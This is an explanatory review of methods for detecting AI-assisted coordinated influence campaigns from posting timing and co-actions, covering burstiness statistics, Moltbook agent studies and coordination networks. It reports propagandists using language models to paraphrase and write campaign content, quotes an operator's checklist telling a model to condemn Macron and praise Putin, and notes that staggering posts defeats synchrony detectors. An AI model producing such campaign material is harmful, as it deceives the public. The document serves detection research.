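# Detecting AI-Generated Coordinated Influence Campaigns from Their Timing

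## What is a coordinated influence campaign, and why look at its timing?

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shift opinion through accounts or outlets that hide who runs them. Many researchers and platforms call this an information operation. Organic activity comes from people acting on their own, without hidden direction. The two can look alike from outside. A thousand accounts that post the same opinion in one evening may belong to a thousand different people or to a single office.

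Facebook, now Meta, introduced the field's best-known term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in July 2018 while it was acting against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had used Facebook to influence the 2016 US presidential election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), reports that the first definition covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. By the time of its *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), Facebook also required that the group aim to manipulate public debate and that fake accounts be central to the operation. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, still requires false identities but no longer requires that aim. A network of fake accounts with a purely commercial purpose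 can therefore fall under Meta's term without being an influence campaign.

Other platforms apply different criteria. When a pro-Beijing network known as Spamouflage attacked the Hong Kong democracy movement across several sites, Google and Twitter classed it as an influence or information operation. Reddit noticed the same one-sided, low-quality material but decided it broke no rules.

### Automated, coordinated and deceptive

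An account is automated if software does its posting, coordinated if it acts with others toward a shared end, and deceptive if it misleads people about who is behind it. Each property can occur without the other two. For example, a weather account that posts on a schedule is only automated, a protest group that asks its members to post at noon is only coordinated, and a man who posts alone and by hand under an invented name and a stolen photograph is only deceptive.

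An influence campaign needs coordination and deception, but not automation. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, found likely bots and human-run accounts working together in malicious campaigns on Twitter, now X. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, accordingly train separate classifiers to find automated accounts and coordinated accounts.

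Some real cases are hard to classify. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away, leaving rows of empty seats. They had coordinated and fooled the organisers, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated the prank as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's users. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities from governments that might have punished them, and Mannocci and colleagues class their conduct as inauthentic but harmless.

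Timestamps can suggest that software runs an account or that several accounts are coordinated. They don't directly show whether the people behind those accounts are lying about who they are, so accusing them of running an influence campaign always requires other evidence.

### How copying gave campaigns away

Influence campaigns once needed teams of writers, so they saved work by posting the same sentence, link or string of hashtags from many accounts. Investigators could search for this repetition.

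Pacheco and colleagues turned this search into a general method. They assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so a "surprising lack of independence" counts as evidence of coordination. First they choose a trace, such as the images that accounts post, and link every account to every image it has used. Then they link accounts that used the same images directly to each other, with a stronger link the more images they have in common. They can give less weight to items so popular that sharing them isn't evidence of coordination. They delete the weak links, and a person inspects the remaining clusters of suspected accounts. For tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they reduced each image to a histogram of its colours so that slightly altered copies still matched.

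Researchers still link accounts by the content they share. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) does so using hashtags, web addresses, similar wording, retweeted accounts and images. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) searched X's Japanese stream for Chinese-language accounts that mostly posted wordings which several accounts shared and at least one repeated. They found 734,173 such accounts, with about 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. X had already suspended 97% of these accounts, against 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. More than 65 million of the posts had the same wording once the researchers removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters. Text matching therefore still catches bulk spam. But nearly all of this material was non-political, so the study doesn't show that text matching would catch a political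 operation that writes its posts carefully.

### What language models take away

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that language models now let a campaign make every message a distinct paraphrase, or a translation into another language, at no extra cost. Suppose one account writes "The port deal will cost us our jobs" and another writes "Ask the dockers where they'll be working next year". The two posts push the same message but have no phrase in common, and neither needs a link or a hashtag. A computer can still measure that they are close in meaning, but so are posts by people who sincerely share an opinion, so this measure flags those people as well.

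DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. She adds that it is still uncertain whether such campaigns change public opinion.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitate news outlets, all part of a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. On 50 of the sites, the published text included fragments of the operators' instructions to the model. One article ended with a complete ten-point checklist, which included instructions to rewrite the source in French, make it different while preserving its essence, mention no other media, condemn President Macron and speak well of Putin.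 The instruction to make the text different, which would reduce overlap between articles, only partly worked. Nearly 10% of the articles still shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a set from the mainstream French press. Copied text can therefore still expose careless operators, but it would be unwise to rely on operators being careless.

### How to score a detector

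Anyone who proposes a replacement for text matching has to show how well it works, and all such work uses a few common measures. For example, a detector might examine 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to a campaign, and flag 150, 80 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, here 80 out of 150, or 53%. Recall is the share of campaign accounts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that it flags, here 70 out of 9,900, or 0.7%. Despite this low rate, almost half the flagged accounts are ordinary, because ordinary accounts greatly outnumber campaign accounts.

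These three measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, but AUC (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. With an AUC of 0.70, the guilty account scores higher in about 70 of every 100 such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. All four measures also apply to single texts, with "machine-written" in place of "guilty".

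### Machine-written text in real data

To estimate how much disinformation machines write, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, ran two detectors over a multilingual collection of social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as machine-written only when one detector rated it as certainly machine-written and the other did not rate it as clearly human-written. The machine-written share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. In a sample of posts on X about the 2024 US election, it rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November.

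These figures are more reliable for the trend than for the exact share. The researchers measured their rule's precision at 93% or better on test collections in which about half or more of the texts were machine-written. When the true share is only one or two in a hundred, false alarms make up a much larger part of what the rule flags. The rule wrongly flagged 1.08% of human-written social media posts, so the whole of the 2021 figure could be error. The later rise is harder to attribute to error. If the rule's measured error rates hold for this data, the true share in 2023 was roughly 1.6%. Both series end in 2024, and the present share is probably higher.

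Detectors of this kind are least reliable on short posts, which campaigns use heavily. Many detectors compute a score for each token (a word or a piece of one) and average over the text, so a short text gives a noisy average. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives the false-positive rate when a threshold set on human texts of n₀ tokens is applied to texts of n tokens. If the average human score does not change with length, the rate is 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)), where z is the original threshold in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human texts will flag 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

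The next test used three real detectors. With Binoculars, a threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written 200-token passages wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token ones. For the other two, the average score of human-written text is lower in short passages, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly all machine-written text. Setting a separate threshold for each length corrected the false-alarm rate, but the detectors still did poorly on short texts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best one caught 59% of machine-written texts at 200 tokens and about 10% at 10 tokens.

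AI-generated text is even harder to detect in other languages and when it is tailored to an audience or platform. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) had 16 models write 17,280 posts in ten languages, many of them aimed at a particular audience or platform. Three of the best multilingual detectors caught 77% of the posts on average, and the smallest share when the models wrote for Twitter. Among posts without obvious glitches, the detectors caught 93% of those that didn't suit their platform at all, but only 67% of those that suited it most convincingly. In *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark of Central European languages, one off-the-shelf detector had an AUC between 0.38 and 0.55 on social media posts, where 0.5 is chance, while a detector tuned on several of those languages reached 0.85 to 0.97.

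So training helps, and the strongest evidence for detecting bots from their text comes from *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026). In that study, two models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Existing detectors had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.70 on these imitations. Detectors trained on them reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on posts from actual AI-run bots on Twitter. When the scores of all posts by each account were averaged, the best detector separated those bots from people with an AUC of 0.99, and about 20 posts per account were enough for 0.97.

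That result is strong, but it has two weaknesses. Other researchers had already identified those bots from posts that exposed them as bots, and the collection dates from 2023, so they were comparatively easy to detect. An operator can also spread the work over many accounts that post only a few times each, which leaves few posts per account to average over. A more basic limit is that many people use language models to polish or translate their own posts, so proving that a machine wrote something does not prove there is a campaign. In one collection of election news that Macko and colleagues examined, 3.27% of the fake articles appeared to be machine-written, compared with 2.61% of the real ones.

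### What timestamps may still hold

A coordinated influence campaign needs many accounts to act toward one end, and a person or program has to decide when they act. Timing analysis relies on the possibility that these decisions leave traces in the timestamps, whatever the content of the posts. Operators can conceal their identity and purpose, but Mannocci and colleagues observe that the actions themselves are usually visible and hard to falsify. For example, the platform rather than the author records the time of a post.

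The traces are of three kinds. The first is the rhythm of a single account, such as one that posts every twenty minutes through the night. The second is synchrony within a group, as when twelve accounts reshare the same post within a minute, then do so again the next day with another post. The third is the timing of the audience's response. Real readers find a post at different moments and pass it to one another, whereas a batch of controlled accounts may arrive together and then go silent.

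Timing is an imperfect sign of coordination. Independent people also post at the same time, for example after a goal in a football final. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls this organic synchronization. Operators can also stagger their posts, which was enough to defeat a synchrony detector in tests by Antonakaki and Ioannidis.

Any claim of suspicious timing depends on a null model, a calculation of what the data would look like if nobody were coordinating. Suppose two accounts each post 24 times a day at random minutes. By chance, they will post in the same minute about 0.4 times a day, or 12 times a month. If both owners live in the same city and post only during the same eight hours, the expected number triples to 36 a month. Thirty shared minutes in a month would therefore be suspicious under the first null model but not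 under the second.

In the 195 Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, about one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original post, before the researchers added any campaign of their own. A rule that treats a two-minute reaction as a sign of orchestration would flag all of these forwards. Mannocci and colleagues count the lack of well-defined null models among the field's basic gaps, and it makes results from different studies hard to compare.

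## What can one account's posting rhythm reveal?

A single account's timestamps show how evenly it spaces its posts, when it goes quiet each day, which hours and days it is busy, and how fast it reacts to other people. Judging this evidence requires some knowledge of how real people spread their activity over time.

### Why people post in bursts

People do most things in bursts. Someone might send five emails in ten minutes, then none until the next morning. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) reviews evidence of this pattern in email, phone calls, library loans, web browsing and Wikipedia editing. The usual comparison is a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. Human activity has more very short gaps and more very long ones than a Poisson process does.

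Researchers disagree about why human activity comes in bursts. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, proposed that people choose tasks by priority, so they finish most tasks quickly and leave a few unimportant ones for a very long time.

Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, argued that daily and weekly routines are enough to explain bursts of email. In their model, a person starts email sessions at a rate that depends on the time of day and the day of the week, and sends several messages in quick succession during each session. The rate at time t is ρ(t) = N_w · p_d(t) · p_w(t), where N_w is the average number of sessions per week and the other two terms describe how sessions are distributed over the day and the week. They tested the model on 83 days of data from 394 email accounts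 at a European university. A statistical test rejected the model for only one account, but rejected a standard bursty curve with no daily cycle for 344. The model is more flexible than that curve because it takes its daily and weekly pattern from each user's own emails. The result shows that sleep, work and sessions can produce the bursts by themselves, but it doesn't rule out Barabási's explanation.

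### The coefficient of variation

The simplest measure of an account's regularity is the coefficient of variation of its inter-post intervals, the times between one post and the next. The coefficient is the standard deviation of these intervals divided by their mean. It is 0 for perfectly regular posting, about 1 for a Poisson process and above 1 for bursty posting.

Suppose an account posts five times, with gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean gap is 4.0 hours. The gaps differ from the mean by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0 hours, and the squares of these differences average 0.005. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.07 hours, and dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02.

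Another account also posts five times, with gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours. The mean is again 4.0 hours, but the differences from it are −3.9, −3.9, −3.8 and 11.6. Their squares average 44.9, so the standard deviation is 6.7 hours and the coefficient is about 1.7. Both accounts made five posts in 16 hours, so counting posts per day could not distinguish them.

With so few posts, the coefficient is unreliable. Five posts have only four gaps between them, and the coefficient for four gaps can't exceed √3, or about 1.73, however bursty the account. Karsai and Jo explain that this ceiling rises roughly with the square root of the number of events, and *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (Kim and Jo, 2016) introduces a corrected measure that removes the effect. Chance can also make an account look regular. The coefficient for five posts made at completely random moments falls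 below 0.5 about 20% of the time.

### Nights, working hours and reaction speed

People sleep, so a few weeks of posts from a human account usually show a stretch of hours with little activity. That stretch hints at a time zone. If an account is always silent between 20:00 and 04:00 UTC, and its owner sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00, the owner's clock is three hours ahead of UTC, which fits Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi. Work schedules give a similar hint, since a person paid to post may stop at weekends and on one country's public holidays. But an ordinary company's press staff may follow the same pattern, as may anyone who only looks at social media on the train to work.

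A sleep gap is convincing only after a fair number of posts. An account that posts at random around the clock has a 26% chance of leaving some eight-hour stretch of the day empty after 10 posts, and about a 1% chance after 20.

Automated accounts can also go silent for long stretches. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) profiles the hourly activity of the 20 most active accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions). None of the 20 spread its activity evenly over the day, and several concentrated it in two to six hours. Some of these narrow windows may reflect a single long run, because accounts needed only 24 hours on the site to be included. Even so, a quiet night is weak evidence that a person runs the account.

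Fast reactions are stronger evidence of automation, though slow ones don't indicate a human, since any program can wait. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) examined 223,316 Moltbook comments. Fewer than one in ten received a direct reply, but half of those replies arrived within 4.55 seconds, and 88% within 30 seconds. Replies on Reddit over the same days were much slower. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. No one can type that fast, so software must have submitted them. Timing alone can't show who wrote them, because a person could have prepared both in advance.

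### The Moltbook Illusion

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and soon became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Many people suspected humans were behind them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to settle the question with the coefficient of variation.

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent on a schedule. Moltbook's instructions set the interval between these wake-ups, called heartbeats, at four hours or more. At each heartbeat, the agent looks at the site and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that an owner telling it to post at odd moments would disturb the rhythm.

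Li counted only posts, because agents also comment whenever someone mentions them. He dropped gaps shorter than one second as duplicate submissions and required at least five posts per account, which left 9,838 of 55,932 accounts. He classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this rule, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear. The median coefficient was 1.08.

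The upper threshold is hard to justify. Random timing produces a coefficient of 1, so a program that posted at random moments could score above or below the threshold. The lower threshold is also strict. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours but posts on only a fraction p of its wake-ups, chosen at random, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at a random half of its wake-ups scores 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group even though no human is involved. To score below 0.5, it must post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

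Li also traced six of the site's viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and reported that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But he could classify only four of those accounts by timing. Since 15.3% of all scored accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

Li compared the timing classes with two other possible signs of human influence: promotional or task-like wording, and the type of X account that owned the agent. Neither was significantly associated with the timing classes. He takes this to mean that the three signs measure different things. That is possible, but it means the other two signs don't support the timing classes.

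Li's main check therefore relied on a shutdown. After a security breach, he writes, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li sees this as confirmation that irregular accounts have attentive human owners.

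This check has serious problems. Elsewhere in the paper Li reports that the regular agents came back first, because they needed no reconnecting. Li also dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours, but the archive that Eziz analysed has a continuous stream of comments from early on 2 February, and *Autoreflection* quotes Moltbook posts from 1 and 2 February. Without a reliable shutdown, or a set of accounts whose controllers were known in advance, Li's percentages measure how regular the accounts were but don't establish how many had humans behind them.

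### Why the same statistic gave opposite verdicts

Two months later, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, calculated the same statistic for the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still active at the end of their data, and found 99 irregular. By Li's reasoning, humans would have been prompting nearly all of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead concluded that the accounts were automated, because they acted faster than any person could. More than a quarter of all the gaps were shorter than one second. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

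| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | 100 most active |
| Period | 14 days | 40 days |
| Actions counted | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Gaps under one second | Dropped | Kept |
| Threshold for "irregular" | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or above |
| Share irregular | 54.8% | 99% |
| Interpretation | Human prompting | Automated batches |

Much of the difference comes from which actions are counted and how tiny gaps are treated. Suppose a program posts 20 comments half a second apart, waits 30 minutes, and repeats this all day. Each cycle has 19 gaps of half a second and one of 1,800 seconds, so the coefficient is about 4.3. The program would count as strongly human-influenced under Li's rule if the rule applied to comments. Yet the program is perfectly regular, and the coefficient would be 0 if it measured only the time between the starts of successive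 batches.

The coefficient also discards the timescale, because it divides by the mean. Gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 seconds give the same 1.7 as gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours. A person could easily post at the intervals in hours, but is very unlikely to post at the intervals in seconds when writing substantial comments.

A change of schedule can also make an automated account look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to show that the site changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, within Li's 14-day window. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days, then exactly every 30 minutes for another five, would have a coefficient of about 1.2. Li would have counted it as human-influenced, even though it had followed its instructions.

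Not all owners followed the site's schedule. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarted sessions by hand when servers failed or the site's limits blocked them. *Autoreflection* lists other reasons an agent may act off schedule, including mentions by other agents, a laptop that shuts down and an owner who runs out of paid model usage. It agrees with Li that a steady rhythm kept up day and night for a week is strong evidence of automation, but argues that an irregular rhythm doesn't prove a human is involved.

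Eziz looked for the four-hour heartbeat across the whole site. He mapped the times of 220,461 comments onto a four-hour cycle and measured how tightly they clustered, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all at the same point in the cycle). The result was 0.03. Individual agents could still have been regular, because agents that each commented exactly every four hours but started at different times could together spread their comments evenly over the cycle.

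### From rhythm to changes in behaviour

Bot detectors used timing long before Moltbook. DeBot (2016) looked for accounts whose activity rose and fell together, even with small delays between them. Digital DNA (2016) wrote each account's actions as a string of letters and looked for long stretches that many accounts shared. RTbust (2019) looked for groups of accounts with similar patterns of delay between a tweet and their retweets of it. All three found bots mainly by comparing accounts with each other, so they didn't need to define a normal human rhythm.

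A newer approach measures how much an account's behaviour changes over time. Ariyarathne and colleagues begin with BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization), a notation that turns an account's history into strings of symbols. T stands for a post, r for a reshare, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause, so a reply, a pause, a post, a pause and a reshare become "p.T.r". A second string records what each post contained, such as text, links or hashtags.

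Ariyarathne and colleagues then cut each string into segments, for example wherever the account paused for more than an hour, and measure how different the segments are. One of their measures relies on file compression. If C(s) is the size of segment s after compression, the distance between segments s₁ and s₂ is

[C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))] / max(C(s₁), C(s₂)),

where s₁s₂ is the two segments joined together. If each segment compresses to 20 bytes and the pair to 22, the distance is 0.1, because the second segment mostly repeats the first. If the pair compresses to 38 bytes, the distance is 0.9. A histogram of these distances for actions and another for content give 20 numbers per account, and a classifier labels the account by comparing those numbers with accounts it already knows.

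Human accounts changed moderately from one segment to the next. Bots often changed either very little, as a fixed program would, or a great deal, perhaps because their owners had repurposed them. On 32,056 bots and 42,773 human accounts from Twitter, the method reached an F1 score of 0.86, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Botometer, an established bot detector that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92 on the same accounts.

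The researchers also tested the method on 32 influence campaigns that Twitter had exposed. It averaged 0.88, against 0.76 for a detector based on accounts being active at the same times and 0.53 for one based on shared retweets. But on a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts, the method scored 0.94, while the other two each scored 0.99.

These scores are probably higher than the method would achieve in practice. Each test used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, and the classifier had already learned from other members of the same campaign. An investigator looking for an unknown campaign has no such examples. Judging by the scores, the method also wrongly flags roughly one ordinary account in nine. If only one account in a hundred belonged to a campaign, more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be ordinary.

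### Automation is not deception

Even a perfect test for automation would not show whether an account is deceptive. Every account on Moltbook is supposed to belong to an AI agent, so an automated posting rhythm there is no sign that anyone is being misled. The test would also miss campaigns staffed by people. Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest that the use of real people helps explain why some campaigns in their data were hard to distinguish from ordinary users.

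Li's clearest evidence of manipulation came from comparing accounts. Four accounts had written 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all he had collected by then, and had posted almost all of them on a single day. On 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The wording would not have linked them, because each account's comments varied more than a typical account's. Given the short gaps, a single script probably controlled all four accounts, but the timing doesn't show who ran it or why.

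## How do researchers find groups of accounts that act in step?

Li's four Moltbook accounts were easy to notice because they commented so much. Most campaigns are harder to spot, so an investigator without suspects has to compare every account with every other, which means almost 50 million pairs for 10,000 accounts.

Researchers find these groups by building a coordination network, a graph that links accounts by how often they perform the same action on the same object. The linked accounts need not follow each other or have ever communicated. The image-matching method of Pacheco and colleagues produces one such network, and Weber and Neumann (2020) built a time limit into their version in *Who's in the Gang*.

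### From posts to suspected groups

Researchers first choose which accounts to compare. Accounts that post little provide too little evidence, so Pacheco and colleagues dropped those with fewer than ten reshares when they studied reshares, and those with fewer than eight posts when they studied timing. Comparing only active accounts also saves computing time, but it can exclude much of a campaign. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) examined nine campaigns that platforms had exposed, along with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics at the time. They kept an account only if it had used at least ten different hashtags, ten different links or ten different reshared posts, ignoring any item that fewer than ten accounts had used. This filter excluded about half of the 9,822 campaign accounts and 96.5% of the 141,980 ordinary ones.

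Researchers next choose a co-action, which is an action that two accounts both take on the same object. Resharing the same post is the most common choice in the studies that Mannocci and colleagues review. Others include posting the same link, mentioning the same person, replying to the same post, and following or reporting the same account. Each choice is a guess about how the campaign works. Accounts promoting a website will probably share links to it, while accounts promoting a politician will probably reshare his posts. These co-actions don't depend on wording, so they can link accounts whose AI-written posts have no phrase in common.

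The analyst then sets a time window, the longest gap at which two actions still count as simultaneous. The simplest approach divides time into adjacent blocks. With one-minute blocks, reshares at 12:00:01 and 12:00:59 count as simultaneous, but reshares at 12:00:59 and 12:01:01 do not. Overlapping windows, each starting before the previous one ends, reduce this problem but take more computing. Analysts can also open a window whenever a relevant action occurs. One study of attacks on the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation, linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its publication. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the usual rationale that many people may share the same link, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time unless they are coordinating.

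The analyst then counts co-actions for each pair of accounts. If two accounts each reshare ten posts, and six of those are the same posts reshared within the time window, the link between the accounts gets a weight of 6.

Raw counts like this favour busy accounts, so most researchers adjust them. A common adjustment is cosine similarity, which in the simplest case divides the number of shared items by the square root of the product of the two accounts' totals. For the pair above, the result is 6/√(10 × 10) = 0.6. If one account had reshared 1,000 posts, the result would be 6/√(10 × 1,000) = 0.06.

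Researchers use TF-IDF, a weighting from text search, to give popular items less weight. Silva and colleagues multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, the multiplier is 6.9 for a post that ten of them reshared and 1.1 for a post that 5,000 reshared.

After these adjustments, the analyst deletes the weak links. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of links in their image study and the strongest 0.5% in their studies of retweets and timing. A high cut-off reduces false accusations. But keeping a fixed percentage always leaves some links, even if the data contain no campaign.

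Finally, the analyst looks for groups. The simplest kind is a connected component, a set of accounts joined by the remaining links, either directly or through other accounts. Some researchers instead use the Louvain or Leiden algorithm, which searches for the division into groups with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how much more link strength falls inside the groups than random linking would put there. Weber and Neumann add a stricter stage, in which their algorithm starts from the strongest link in each Louvain group and keeps adding the next strongest link attached to those already chosen. It stops when another link would lower the average strength sharply or bring it below the average for the whole network.

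This last choice greatly affects which accounts get flagged. Weber and Neumann tried three methods on about 116,000 tweets from an Australian regional election in 2018. Their own algorithm flagged 633 accounts, a nearest-neighbour method 1,041, and a simple cut-off on link strength 85. Only 56 accounts were on both of the longer lists.

In their White Helmets study, Pacheco and colleagues found two groups of accounts with suspiciously similar retweets. The final inspection showed, surprisingly, that one group attacked the organisation and the other supported it.

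### How often strangers coincide

Two unconnected accounts that each post 24 times a day at random moments will often post at nearly the same time by chance. To calculate how often, an analyst can divide the day into 720 two-minute bins. There are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to pair a post from one account with a post from the other, and each pair has a 1 in 720 chance of falling in the same bin. The accounts' posts will therefore coincide about 0.8 times a day on average, or 11 times in 14 days. The standard deviation is about 3.3, so most such pairs of accounts will have between 5 and 18 coincidences over the 14 days.

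If the owners of two accounts post only during the same 12 hours, their posts fall into 360 two-minute bins instead of 720, and the expected number of coincidences doubles to about 22 in 14 days. If they posted around the clock, only about one pair in 360 would coincide that often.

In general, the expected number of coincidences per day is n₁n₂ Σ p₁(b)p₂(b). Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts per day, p₁(b) and p₂(b) are the chances that a given post by each account falls in bin b, and the sum covers all the bins. The total depends on how far the two daily schedules overlap:

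| Schedules of the two accounts | Expected coincidences in 14 days |
|---|---|
| Both post around the clock | 11 |
| Both post during the same 12 hours | 22 |
| Each posts for 12 hours, 6 of them shared | 11 |
| Each posts for 12 hours, none of them shared | 0 |
| Each makes half its posts in the same lunch hour, the rest at random | 70 |

Researchers who use a null model without daily cycles will therefore wrongly flag people who are active at the same time only because they share a lunch hour. They will also miss two accounts that coincide eight times even though their usual hours never overlap.

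An analyst can build daily cycles into the null model by moving each account's posts to different days while keeping their times of day, then counting the coincidences again. But this hides some coordination. If a campaign's accounts all post at 09:00 every day, the shuffled data will contain the same coincidences, and the campaign will look normal.

Comparing many pairs of accounts also produces false matches. If an operator synchronises one post a day between two accounts that are otherwise active during the same 12 hours, that adds 14 coincidences in 14 days and brings the expected total to about 36. Only about one innocent pair in 200 would reach 36 by chance. But 1,000 accounts with these habits form 499,500 pairs, so roughly 2,500 innocent pairs would look as suspicious as the coordinated one. If the operator staggers the posts instead, the extra 14 coincidences disappear.

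Requiring the accounts to act on the same object greatly reduces these accidents, because strangers would have to choose both the same moment and the same post. Even so, Pacheco and colleagues obtained some results from timestamps alone. They studied tweets about cryptocurrencies from 2017 and 2018, looking for groups that promoted a coin to raise its price before selling it. They divided time into 30-minute intervals and linked accounts that had posted in the same ones.

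Intervals this long produce many accidental matches. The two round-the-clock accounts above would match by chance 12 times a day. The minimum of eight posts per account also mattered, because two unrelated accounts that each posted once, in the same half hour, would have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum.

The researchers found that some of the strongest links were between accounts promoting the coins Verge, Enjin and DigiByte during one week of December 2017. On each day of that week, prices jumped after large numbers of synchronised tweets. Other groups in the network were spam or coordinated advertising.

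### Testing real links against chance

Pacheco and colleagues suggested that future work should test each connection between accounts against a null model. Silva and colleagues have done this for reshares, hashtags and URLs. They simulate each account taking the same number of actions but picking items at random, with popular items more likely to be picked. They run 100,000 simulations for each combination of activity levels. The p-value of a real pair of accounts is (1 + β)/(1 + 100,000), where β is the number of simulated similarities at least as high as the observed one.

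In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity in hashtags, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, because two very busy accounts would usually be even more similar by chance. In the simulations, the median similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500. Cosine similarity therefore doesn't fully correct for activity, so a single cut-off would wrongly flag busy accounts and miss quiet ones.

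Individual links were rarely convincing. Among roughly 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. The best-performing version of the method therefore combines evidence by multiplying a pair's p-values across the three types of item, then multiplying the results across all of an account's partners. The products aren't true probabilities, because the evidence overlaps, but researchers can use them to rank accounts by suspicion.

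This ranking had an average AUC of about 0.75 across the nine campaigns. The AUC was almost perfect for one Venezuelan campaign and 0.97 for the Cuban one. For one Iranian campaign it was 0.34, so the method usually rated ordinary accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts.

The null model does not account for when the actions occurred or which topics each person follows, so two people who share an interest can still look coordinated. It also takes each item's popularity from data that may include the campaign, so if a large campaign makes its own hashtag popular, the accounts that used it will look less coordinated than they are.

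### How long should the window be?

When co-actions have a time limit, the length of the window largely determines which accounts are flagged as suspicious. Weber and Neumann tested four window lengths, looking for accounts that retweeted the same tweets. They used two datasets, the Australian election collection and the 2016 tweets of 1,381 accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency.

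| Window | Election accounts flagged | Of these, also flagged at 15 minutes | Russian accounts flagged | Of these, also flagged at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 633 | – | 113 | – |
| 1 hour | 619 | 218 | 77 | 34 |
| 6 hours | 503 | 93 | 98 | 29 |
| 1 day | 815 | 100 | 69 | 25 |

Longer windows may have flagged ordinary users in the election data, but that can't explain the Russian results, because every account in that dataset belonged to the operation. Different window lengths revealed different parts of the same organisation, and no single window flagged more than about 8% of the accounts.

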